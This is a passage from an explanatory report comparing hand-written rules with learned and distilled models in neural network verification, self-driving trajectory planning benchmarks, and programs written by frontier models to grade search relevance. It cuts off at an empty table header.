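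Verification tools have improved since Reluplex. An annual competition uses the same ACAS Xu networks, and its 186 problems include checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45. Some of these problems originally took days or never finished, but the 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Some tools also produce a proof that a separate program can check, which addresses the problem of rounded arithmetic. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tested ways of shortening such proofs on the ACAS Xu networks, among others.

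These advances do not yet extend to small models distilled from frontier language models. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes problems involving an image network with 138 million parameters, but the properties concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. Another set of problems uses transformers, the design behind language models, cut down to two or three layers because larger ones are hard to verify. The student models that read radiology reports had up to 3 billion parameters. Their desired behavior is also harder to specify. A solver can work with "never advise clear of conflict when an intruder is 1,500 feet ahead and closing" because it is a statement about numbers, but nobody can write "never overlook a fracture" as a range of inputs, since that would require listing every way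 a radiologist might describe one.

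## Planning a car's path: textbook planners and learned ones

ACAS Xu only has to choose among five advisories, whereas a self-driving car has to choose a *trajectory*, which is a path plus the time at which the car should reach each point on it. The car needs a new trajectory several times a second. In most self-driving systems, perception software finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data, and prediction software estimates where the vehicles and pedestrians will go. The *planner* uses both to produce a trajectory for the next few seconds, and a controller turns it into steering, acceleration and braking.

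Neural networks have largely replaced hand-written methods in perception and prediction. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) reports that planning has been slower to change. A rule-based planner searches for a trajectory using hand-written equations and cost functions, while most learned planners imitate recorded human drivers. Most of the comparisons below therefore involve models trained on human driving rather than on a frontier model's outputs, so the results apply only partly to distilled models.

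### The nuPlan benchmark

Much of the evidence comes from nuPlan, a dataset and simulator that Karnchanachari and colleagues built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test starts from a recorded moment and typically lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and near-perfect positions for everything around the car.

An open-loop test replays the recording regardless of what the planner proposes, and scores the proposal by how close it comes to what the human driver did over the next eight seconds. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements ("non-reactive") or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance ("reactive").

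The closed-loop score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The simulator then multiplies the average by penalties. A car that does everything right but covers only 60% of the expected distance scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16, or 88 out of 100. If it also causes a collision with another vehicle, it scores 0.

### How PDM-Closed plans

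Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, introduced a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed. It extends the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following other cars that dates from 2000. IDM sets the car's acceleration to

a · (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²)

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the gap the car should keep. The exponent δ controls how early the car eases off as it nears its target speed. Take a = 1 meter per second squared, δ = 4, a car traveling at half its target speed, and a desired gap of 10 meters. With 20 meters of space, the car accelerates at 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69. At 10 meters it slows very slightly, and at 5 meters it brakes at about 3 meters per second squared.

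IDM follows one line at one target speed. Dauner and colleagues found that any single target speed made the car too aggressive in some scenarios and too slow in others, so PDM-Closed tries several:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and takes their center line.
2. It forecasts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It uses IDM to generate 15 proposals, one for each combination of five target speeds (20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the speed limit) and three positions (on the center line, or a meter to either side).
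4. It simulates each proposal for four seconds, including the errors the controller will make in following it.
5. It scores the results for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort, and picks the highest.
6. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard instead.

Suppose a parked van sticks out slightly into the lane. The proposals along the center line either clip the van or stop behind it, but one a meter to the left gets past, and the planner picks it because it makes more progress. If the van blocks the whole lane, all 15 proposals stop or crash, and the car waits behind it indefinitely.

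Each part of PDM-Closed's design raises its score. The full planner scored 92 in reactive traffic, compared with 89 without the sideways shifts, 88 without the range of speeds and 86 without the forecasts.

### Good predictions and bad driving

Dauner and colleagues compared planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The first four planners in the table are networks trained on human driving.

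| Planner | Closed loop, reactive | Closed loop, non-reactive | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| IDM (rules) | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| Replay of the human's own path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

PDM-Closed beat the best of the four imitators by 20 points, and even plain IDM beat all four. The order nearly reverses in open-loop tests, which measure how well a planner predicts what a human driver will do. PDM-Open won those tests. It is a small network whose only inputs are the center line of the route and the car's own recent motion. Because it has no information about other vehicles, predicting a human driver evidently takes only a small part of the skill needed to drive.

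In one scenario, the planner with the better open-loop score drives worse. IDM takes a different lane from the human driver, which ruins its open-loop score, but it stays on the road throughout. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane correctly, but when it drives, it extrapolates from its own small errors and veers off the road. Imitators are prone to compounding errors of this kind.

The 2023 nuPlan competition averaged open-loop and closed-loop scores, and a hybrid of PDM-Closed and GC-PGP won it against 24 other teams. The team finished a simpler version too late to enter. In that version, a small network adjusts only the part of PDM-Closed's trajectory more than two seconds ahead. The controller never uses that part, so the car drives exactly as PDM-Closed would, but the open-loop score rises from 42 to 84. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole trajectory, the reactive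 score fell from 92 to 58.

The test suited PDM-Closed in some ways. Its scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's own, so it chose among proposals using nearly the same criteria it was graded on. The reactive traffic also follows IDM, which Karnchanachari and colleagues note may favor planners built on the same assumptions. That can't fully explain the result, since PDM-Closed did just as well when the other cars repeated their recorded movements. A bigger reservation is that the test gave it perfect perception, which no real car has.

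A planner trained by imitation can do much worse in a new city. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a version of Urban Driver only on Las Vegas, where it scored 57 in reactive traffic. It scored 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. They report no matching test of a rule-based planner, though one that follows the mapped lanes would at least start on the correct side of the road.

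### Blocked lanes and accident sites

Val14 contains mostly ordinary driving. To test rarer situations, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues added obstacles, pedestrians and new destinations to nuPlan scenarios (*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, 2024). Their benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios. A planner that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores 0. They tested every planner without further training or adjustment.

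PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42. It scored 0 at accident sites, where it stopped behind the crashed cars. In the 30 scenarios that required a lane change, it never reached the goal lane but still scored 62 because it drove safely in the wrong one. With jaywalkers it did worse than plain IDM (48 against 66), in one case because it swerved around the pedestrians at speed when it could have stopped.

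The five learned planners in the same test did worse still, with overall scores from 4 to 25. Only DTPP got past any of the accident sites. Several drove off the road or hit other cars while changing lanes, which PDM-Closed never did.

Fan, Cui and colleagues (2025) show in *SAH-Drive* that later learned planners have overtaken PDM-Closed. Their own planner, also called SAH-Drive, is a hybrid that runs PDM-Closed most of the time and switches to a network's proposals when PDM-Closed's scores drop.

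| Planner | Overall | Construction | Accident | Jaywalkers | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 18 | 0 | 48 | 9 |
| DTPP (learned) | 25 | 18 | 18 | 44 | 0 |
| Pluto (learned) | 48 | 54 | 9 | 56 | 17 |
| Diffusion-ES (learned, with search) | 57 | 71 | 51 | 13 | 52 |
| SAH-Drive (hybrid) | 64 | 72 | 44 | 47 | 78 |

Diffusion-ES generates trajectories that resemble human driving and then searches for better variants. It is good at finding a way around obstacles but bad at stopping for people who step into the road. It also takes about five seconds to plan one trajectory, which is far too long for a moving car.

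These results don't show whether rules can't handle blocked lanes or PDM-Closed lacked the rules for them. Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) settled much of this question in *RAD-LAD* by extending PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed picks its lanes once, at the start of the scenario, and a comment in its code marks the conditions for picking them again as unfinished. The extended planner, RAD, searches for lanes at every step and includes neighboring ones, even those for oncoming traffic. It also favors trajectories that end nearer the destination and relaxes the rules about driving direction and road edges when something blocks the way.

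RAD scored 72 on interPlan, 30 points more than PDM-Closed, and did no worse on Val14. So most of the failure came from missing rules, as with many of XCON's errors in the factories. But Ghosh and colleagues wrote the new rules after interPlan had exposed the gaps, so the result is better evidence that rules can be repaired than that they can handle unforeseen situations. RAD also isn't entirely hand-written, because it adds maneuvers taken from human driving logs, and the published tests don't show how much of the 30-point gain came from them.

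The same project's learned planner, LAD, is unusually close to the small models in this comparison. It is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on human trajectories and on questions and answers about traffic scenes written by a larger language model, Qwen2.5-32B. LAD scored 40 on interPlan. On another nuPlan test set, Test14-hard, adding the language model and the questions and answers raised its score from 68.9 to 70.8. This gain is small, and because LAD learned to drive from human trajectories, a small model that learned from a frontier model's trajectories might do better or worse.

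Combining RAD and LAD gave a score of 74. Each of the 80 scenarios is worth 1.25 points, so the hybrid's lead over RAD alone is equivalent to fewer than two scenarios.

In an earlier experiment by Hallgarten and colleagues, language models scored between 16 and 22 when they wrote the trajectory themselves. When they only chose a maneuver, such as "merge left" or "stop and wait", and PDM-Closed carried it out, the score reached 53 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. All the models in that test are now several generations old.

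### More realistic traffic

In IDM traffic, each car stays on its center line and reacts only to whatever is directly ahead, so it won't edge over to let someone turn. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead used a network to generate humanlike movements for the most relevant nearby cars, while the rest followed the recording.

On randomly chosen scenarios, this lowered PDM-Closed's score only from 91.6 to 90.6, which kept it ahead of the learned planners. The results were different on Test14-hard, which consists of scenarios that PDM-Closed finds difficult.

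| Planner, on Test14-hard | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| IDM (rules) | 62.3 | 57.5 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| Replay of the human's own path | 68.8 | 85.9 |

Both of the stronger learned planners overtook PDM-Closed. Three weaker ones remained behind it, and one of those also lost points. The last row suggests that the new traffic is more realistic, since a recorded human path now fits in much better. The new traffic may also favor the learned planners, because both imitate human drivers, much as IDM traffic favored PDM-Closed.

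On the standard benchmark, the strongest planners now combine hand-built rules with learning. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) collects published scores for Val14 and Test14-hard, with reactive and non-reactive traffic, and a hybrid scores highest in all four cases. In reactive traffic, using rules to refine Diffusion Planner's output raises its score from 82.8 to 92.9 on Val14 and from 69.2 to 82.0 on Test14-hard. CaRL, a network trained by reinforcement learning without a human teacher, comes close on Val14 with a score of 90.6.

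### Sixteen textbook planners on a network's perception

All of these tests give the planner perfect information. A real car's planner has to rely on perception software that makes mistakes, and a rule that depends on exact positions might work poorly there. Look tested this with UniAD, an *end-to-end* model, which is trained as a whole to turn camera images into a trajectory. He kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only the planner. UniAD's own planner learned from human driving logs, but a hand-written step then moves its trajectory away from predicted obstacles, so the learned side of this comparison also includes a rule.

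Each replacement combines one of four ways of choosing a path with one of four ways of choosing the motion along it. The path can be:

- a reference line that follows the road and ignores obstacles;
- the cheapest route across a grid of half-meter squares, found with a standard search called A\*;
- a route found by hybrid A\*, which uses only curves that a car can drive;
- a route found by RRT\*, which grows a tree of random points towards the goal.

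A *lattice* planner generates many smooth curves and selects the best-scoring one that avoids a collision. An *optimization* planner starts from several guesses and adjusts steering and acceleration to improve the score. A *speed search* keeps the path fixed and varies only the speed. The *dynamic window* method limits the search to speeds and turns the car can reach in the next half second and rejects any that would leave it unable to stop before an obstacle.

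The planners had no detailed map. They used UniAD's output for the road, the other vehicles and the forecasts, and sent a path of six points to the same controller. The test used HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from 3D reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars into them. Its score is the share of the route completed times an average for safety, comfort and staying on the road. Over 436 scenarios, UniAD's planner scored 32.0 out of 100.

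| | Lattice | Optimization | Speed search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | **41.8** | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

Nine of the sixteen combinations beat UniAD's planner. The best, hybrid A\* with optimization, gained 9.7 points with a standard error of 1.4, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain, even after sixteen tries. Look had set the planners' parameters on a different dataset and did not adjust them for HUGSIM.

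The average of the sixteen is only 33.5, however, so picking a textbook planner at random would have gained about a point and a half. Earlier benchmarks would not have identified the best one either. The lattice planner that follows the road or route did best on nuPlan and in open-loop tests on the driving dataset nuScenes, but it scored 34.9 on HUGSIM. All sixteen hit things less often per step than UniAD's planner, but most drove more slowly and covered less of the route, and only the two best got further.

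The gain depended heavily on what the inserted car was doing:

| Inserted car | Gain and standard error | Hybrid A\* with optimization | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | +18.8 ± 4.2 | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Oncoming | +17.8 ± 4.1 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossing | +15.1 ± 8.0 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Driving the same way | +10.8 ± 3.4 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Several types | +9.8 ± 5.4 | 30.9 | 21.1 |
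| None | +8.1 ± 3.0 | 67.4 | 59.3 |
| Steering at the vehicle | −1.0 ± 2.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |

The textbook planner's two largest gains are in situations it checks for explicitly. It treats most standing cars as obstacles and looks for a path around them. UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. For a moving car, the textbook planner compares its own planned position with the car's forecast position at each moment, so it can wait or make room. The gains for crossing cars and mixed types are less certain, at under two standard errors.

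The rules didn't help against cars that steer at the vehicle. UniAD's forecasts don't anticipate the other car's turn, so the textbook planner checks its path against a predicted future with no collision. In the scenarios where the textbook planner lost most, it drove more slowly than UniAD's own planner and was still in the way when the other car arrived, while UniAD's planner had already driven past. The textbook planner also left the route more often at turns, because UniAD often failed to detect the road that the route took.

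The textbook planner's gain doesn't appear to come simply from caution. It does pull away more slowly, reaching 2.2 meters per second after one second compared with 3.5 for UniAD's, but Look grouped the scenarios by speed and found the opposite of what caution would produce. The textbook planner gained 4.0 points where it was much slower over the first four seconds and 14.6 where the two drove at nearly the same speed.

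The swap also helps separate planning errors from perception errors. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the fault lay with the learned planner. In 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment doesn't show whether perception or planning was at fault. Running the planners with the simulator's true positions would have helped distinguish the two, but Look did not include that test.

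HUGSIM also doesn't penalize driving in the oncoming lane, which may inflate the scores of planners that search for their own path. On nuPlan, which does penalize it, hybrid A\* with optimization scored 81.6 on Val14 in non-reactive traffic, while the lattice planner on the mapped route scored 90.0. Hybrid A\* scored lower partly because its paths cut corners through the oncoming lane.

UniAD dates from 2023, and stronger learned models exist. On the same 436 scenarios, WA-JEPA scored 44.9, three points more than the best textbook planner, though it did worse in the second-hardest of the four scenario groups. DriveZero-Scale (48.7) and TerraTransfer++ (54.7) scored higher, but on other versions of the test, so those scores are only roughly comparable. All three models use their own perception systems, so their scores don't show whether the gains come from better planning or better perception.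 Nobody has yet repeated the swap with one of them.

### What Tesla and Waymo do

Tesla has moved furthest from written rules. According to the release notes for version 12 of its driver-assistance software, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for driving on city streets (Electrek, *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving*). Highway driving used hand-written commands until late September 2024 (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving*).

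In Tesla's FSD V12, the teacher is again human driving, including its bad habits. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a demonstration in which the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line, and Musk had to intervene when it nearly ran a red light. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of human drivers come to a full stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had given the network special training to obey the signs because regulators insisted. In the older software, a programmer could write that requirement as a condition.

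It is hard to tell how much the switch improved Tesla's driving. Musk praised owner-collected figures showing 724 highway miles between critical interventions with version 13.2, up from 85 with version 12.5. In city driving, the distance rose only from 21 miles to 40. Hetzner points out that the earlier highway figure mixes software from before and after the switch to a network, and that the rise looks much more gradual when counted from the switch onward. Version 13.2 also ran only on newer cars with a faster computer. Tesla had not released its own data.

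Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, uses distillation in the strict sense. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, December 2025) describes teacher models that are too big to make decisions in a moving car, and the students that do the driving. The underlying model includes a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Gemini, Google's frontier model, to interpret rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. The students are therefore the closest example in commercial driving of small models distilled from a frontier model, although they also draw on Waymo's own driving data and on reinforcement learning in simulation.

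In Waymo's cars, a separate validation layer checks every trajectory the student proposes and can reject it. According to Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, as a rule system would, but is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It is therefore some kind of hybrid, and Waymo has not explained which parts are hand-written rules and which are learned. In the same post, Waymo argues against "brittle human priors" in the driving model itself and for letting data determine what matters.

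Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has more experience of driverless operation than almost anyone, but it also has a commercial reason to say this, since rivals such as Tesla and Wayve are pursuing end-to-end systems. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system, including its lidar, radar and detailed maps. It has not published how often the validation layer rejects a trajectory or how the student would perform without it. Such a layer can reject a path only if it has some sign of the coming collision, and in Look's experiment the textbook planner had no such sign when a car turned towards it.

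## Grading text with programs written by a large model

People wrote the rules in PDM-Closed and the textbook planners, but for many text tasks a frontier model can now write the rules in about a minute. The best evidence on how robust such programs are comes from grading, such as deciding whether a passage answers a search query or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers often have a frontier model grade every item, but the cost grows with the number of items and the grades are hard to check.

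In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) replaced calls to an LLM judge with code. In their method, ExecJudges, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three short programs for each search topic. The programs grade every document found for that topic, and each document's label is the average of its three grades.

### How ExecJudges grades a passage

The test data come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), for which assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grade search results by hand. Before writing a program, Opus 5.5 receives the query, the assessors' definitions of each grade, the proportion of passages that usually get each grade, graded passages from three other topics, and five ungraded passages from the topic itself.

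Each program answers yes-or-no questions about a passage, and a fixed formula outside the program turns the answers into a grade:

| What the program finds | Grade |
|---|---|
| Not about the subject of the query | 0 |
| About the subject, but no answer | 1 |
| An answer that is inexact or buried in other material | 2 |
| The exact answer, in a passage mainly about the query | 3 |

One query is about when the Salvation Army was founded. One of its three programs searches for the organization's name and then for a sentence with both a founding word and the year 1865 or 1878. Opus supplied those years, so the program itself contains the likely answers. All three programs give a 3 to a passage stating that William Booth founded the organization in London in 1865. They give 1, 0 and 1 to a passage that mentions 1878 only as the year the name came into use, and ExecJudges rounds the average of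 0.67 down to 0. The NIST grades for the two passages were also 3 and 0.

A typical program has about 70 lines, mostly search patterns and lists of words. It uses no neural network except in an optional grammar tool, and it always gives the same text the same grade.

### Measuring agreement with the assessors

Percentage agreement is misleading when one grade dominates. In the TREC collection called Robust04, only 3.5% of the test documents are relevant, so a program that marked everything irrelevant would agree with the assessors 96.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

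α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

The program that marks everything irrelevant disagrees with the assessors on 3.5% of documents. Of its labels and theirs combined, 1.75% are "relevant", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 0.0175 × 0.9825, or about 3.4%. Its alpha is therefore slightly below zero, which is a fairer measure of the program than its 96.5% agreement. For scales with several grades, the ordinal version of alpha treats 0 against 3 as a bigger disagreement than 2 against 3.

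*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues, 2025) follows the convention that a value of 0.80 or more indicates good reliability and one from 0.67 to 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions.

### Programs and a classifier with the same 16 labels

Agichtein and colleagues compared the programs with monoT5, a small neural network that ranks search results. For each topic, they trained an add-on for monoT5 on 16 passages graded by human assessors, and gave Opus the same 16 passages when it wrote that topic's programs. The comparison therefore shows how well each method uses a few human labels, but provides little direct evidence about distillation from a frontier model.

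The table gives ordinal alpha on seven collections. The five "DL" collections contain short web passages, while Robust04 and TREC-COVID contain longer documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded passages directly, in lists of up to 100.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Classifier, 16 labels | Sonnet, no labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.706 | 0.559 | 0.626 |
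| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.543 | 0.496 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.635 | 0.713 |
| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.702 | 0.573 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.607 | 0.493 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.131 | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.506 | 0.679 | 0.678 |

With the same labels, the programs beat the classifier on all seven collections. The difference was statistically significant on five, not significant on DL 2019, and untested on DL 2023. The programs did best on queries about a named person or thing, where a relevant passage has to contain the name. The classifier did better when the answer was a number or a comparison, such as the difference between a hotel and a motel.

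The choice of labels helped the programs, though. Agichtein and colleagues picked the 16 passages evenly across the grades, so on Robust04 nine of them were relevant on average. A network trained on that mix marks far too many documents as relevant, whereas Opus was also told how common each grade is. When the researchers reset the network's cut-offs to produce the correct share of each grade, its alpha on Robust04 rose from 0.131 to 0.385, not far below the programs' 0.424.

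Choosing evenly across grades also requires knowing the grades in advance. An assessor with no grades yet would more likely label the top results of a keyword search. With 64 labels chosen that way, the programs' lead on DL 2019 to 2021 shrank to between 0.01 and 0.05, which could be due to chance.

### The one student of a frontier model

Only one system in these tests, a *lexical classifier*, learned from a frontier model's grades. It adds up weighted features such as how many of the query's words a passage contains. Agichtein and colleagues trained it on Sonnet's labels for the 2019 and 2020 topics. It scored 0.307, 0.281 and 0.183 on DL 2019, 2020 and 2021, 0.20 to 0.47 below the programs written without labels.

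The student scored far lower than the topic-specific programs, but it had to handle every topic with one set of weights, while Opus wrote new programs for each topic. When Opus wrote a single program for all topics, that program scored 0.122, 0.076 and −0.091, worse than the student. The advantage therefore comes more from topic-specific knowledge, such as the year 1865, than from using code. The student is also much simpler than the networks that people usually distill.

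A fairer test would be to train a separate network for each topic on Sonnet's grades. Nobody has reported such a test, but Sonnet's own scores give a rough idea of the result. A perfect copy of Sonnet would score 0.559, 0.496 and 0.635 on the first three collections, about the same as the programs written without labels. On TREC-COVID it would score 0.679, compared with 0.508 for the programs. A trained network could do worse than Sonnet if it copied the grades imperfectly, but a student can sometimes slightly beat its teacher, as CheXbert did on radiology reports after its first training stage.

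### More labels, longer documents and weaker writers

With enough human labels, the classifier outperforms the programs. Gienapp and colleagues trained one add-on per topic on 64 to 256 labels from a single assessor, deliberately fitting it to that person's idea of relevance. They recommend 100 to 200 labels per topic. On DL 2020, these classifiers reached an alpha of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for prompted language models. This version of alpha is based only on whether each passage was judged relevant or irrelevant. On nearly the same passages, ExecJudges with 16 labels reached 0.674.

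Part of the classifiers' high score comes from the mix of topics. Nearly every test passage is relevant in some topics and almost none are in others, so getting each topic's share of relevant passages right raises a method's score considerably. On the 28 topics with more than 50 relevant passages, the classifier trained on 64 labels scored 0.681.

More labels can also make the programs worse. In one experiment, Opus received 64 labeled passages per topic, only about five of them relevant. The resulting programs marked too little as relevant, and their alpha fell to 0.33, compared with 0.50 for programs written without labels. The unrepresentative sample hurt both methods, but in opposite directions.

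Longer documents are harder for the programs. Sonnet beat them on Robust04 and TREC-COVID, by 0.09 and 0.17 without labels and by about 0.05 with 16 labels. Some of the shortfall on TREC-COVID came from a hand-made rule tuned on other collections. Agichtein and colleagues had chosen to round averages down because individual programs graded too high on the first three collections. On TREC-COVID the programs graded too low, and rounding to the nearest grade would have raised alpha from 0.508 to 0.576.

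The quality of the model that writes the programs also matters. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, wrote them from the same prompts, alpha dropped to 0.486 on DL 2019, 0.393 on DL 2020 and 0.344 on DL 2021.

### Cold bridging and other blind spots

One DL 2022 query is about the meaning of cold bridging, which is heat escaping through parts of a building that interrupt the insulation. One passage explains it without the usual name: "Think of anything in your wall that's not insulation as a bridge." It then describes heat and cold traveling across that bridge. NIST and Sonnet both graded the passage 2, and the classifier graded it 1. ExecJudges gave it 0 because all three of its programs search for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", and the passage contains none of these phrases. Averaging the programs could not correct an error they all shared. Programs written with 16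 labels failed in the same way.

The classifier tends to err in the other direction. For a query about the politician London Breed, it gave a 2 to a passage about a dog trainer named London, while the programs correctly gave the passage a 0.

On 7,402 passages from DL 2022, the classifier's grade differed from the assessor's by at least two steps 17.0% of the time, compared with 7.7% for programs without labels, 5.6% for programs with 16 labels and 5.3% for Sonnet. The classifier did unusually badly on DL 2022. Its rate on the three earlier collections was 6.7 to 9.1%, about the same as the 8.0 to 8.5% for programs without labels. Programs with the same 16 labels did better than both, at 3.9 to 5.3%.

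The programs' worst errors are concentrated in a few topics. On DL 2019 and 2020, programs written without labeled examples gave a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that deserved a 3, and four topics in each year accounted for at least 90% of these mistakes. If Opus misjudges what counts as evidence for a topic, the programs can silently reject most of that topic's best passages. Sixteen labeled examples cut the share of 3s graded as 0 to 1.2% on DL 2019 and 8.1% on DL 2020. For a query about family advocates, for example, the original programs mainly accepted passages that named family or parent advocates. The labeled examples included nurse and victim advocates, and the new programs accepted a wider range of passages.

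Adding criteria did not help. In one variant, Opus listed three to nine requirements for the topic and then wrote a check for each. Every check was another phrase search that could fail, and failing a basic one set the grade to 0. This variant did not differ significantly from a single ordinary program on DL 2019 and 2020, and it scored 0.044 lower on DL 2021.

TREC uses the grades to rank search engines, a task in which grading errors matter less. *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. For programs without labels, it was 0.87 to 0.91 across all the engines entered in DL 2019 to 2022. Among the ten best engines of 2022, it was only 0.24, rising to 0.69 with 16 labels. The programs can separate good engines from bad ones but are much less reliable at picking the best.

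### General programs for judging answers

Topic-specific programs suit search, where hundreds of documents share a query. Chatbot answers usually need general criteria such as accuracy or clarity, which are harder to express in code. *ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) had three frontier models turn such criteria into Python and used the code to pick the better of two texts. GPT-5.5 also judged the same pairs directly. Each figure for the programs comes from the best of nine sets, chosen after seeing the results. On arguments, the programs picked correctly 91% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5. On general chatbot answers, the figures were 75% and 79%. On health questions, the programs reached 53%, barely better than chance, while GPT-5.5 reached 64%.

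The code also had ordinary bugs. A scoring function for medical accuracy listed a maximum of 20 points, but its parts added up to 19. Anyone who reads the function can find that mistake, although a chatbot's developer could also read it to learn what earns points.

PAJAMA, which Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, describe, uses a larger committee of programs. It works in four steps:

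1. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 80 programs, each scoring an answer on one of ten criteria, such as relevance, completeness or logical coherence. A coherence program might compare the words in successive parts of the answer and subtract points for an abrupt ending.
2. Each program scores both answers and votes for the higher one. If the scores are too close, it abstains.
3. The system tests the programs on up to 500 labeled pairs and keeps the best 8 to 21.
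4. A statistical model estimates how reliable each program is and combines the votes.

Across five datasets, the committee picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and well below GPT-4.1's 87.7%. The programs worked fairly well on unfamiliar data. When Huang and colleagues used a committee's programs on a different dataset, after resetting the thresholds and selection, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average and 6.9 points at most.

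### Training a network on the programs' verdicts

Programs can also label data for training a network, which may then learn patterns the programs lack. ALCHEmist, Huang's earlier project and the source of the YouTube example, tested this on eight text datasets. Networks trained on labels from GPT-3.5's programs beat those trained on GPT-3.5's own labels on five of the eight. The widest gap was on cancer documents, where the networks using the programs' labels scored 96.8% against 71.6%. Their largest loss was on Yelp reviews.

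The same project includes a rare comparison of human-written rules with LLM-written programs. The table shows how well networks performed after training on labels from each source, measured by F1 in the text-message spam column and by accuracy in the others.

| Who wrote the rules | YouTube spam | Text-message spam | Yelp reviews | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 89 | 76 | 73 |
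| GPT-3.5 | 89 | 90 | 57 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | 89 | 93 | 82 | 75 |
| Claude 3 | 72 | 89 | 83 | 70 |

GPT-4's programs matched or beat the human rules on all four datasets. The 73 human rules for text messages covered only 41% of messages, while ten programs from any of the models covered all of them. The Yelp result suggests that GPT-3.5's programs did poorly there as much because of the model that wrote them as because a review's mood is hard to detect by keyword.

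With PAJAMA, Huang and colleagues tried the same approach on *reward models*, networks that score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They took 20,000 pairs of answers from each of two datasets and, for each dataset, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model once on GPT-4's verdicts and once on the programs' verdicts. The reward model trained on GPT-4's verdicts is a student distilled directly from GPT-4. RewardBench is an outside test with pairs of answers drawn from chat, reasoning and safety.

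| Training set and source of verdicts | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench | Cost of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
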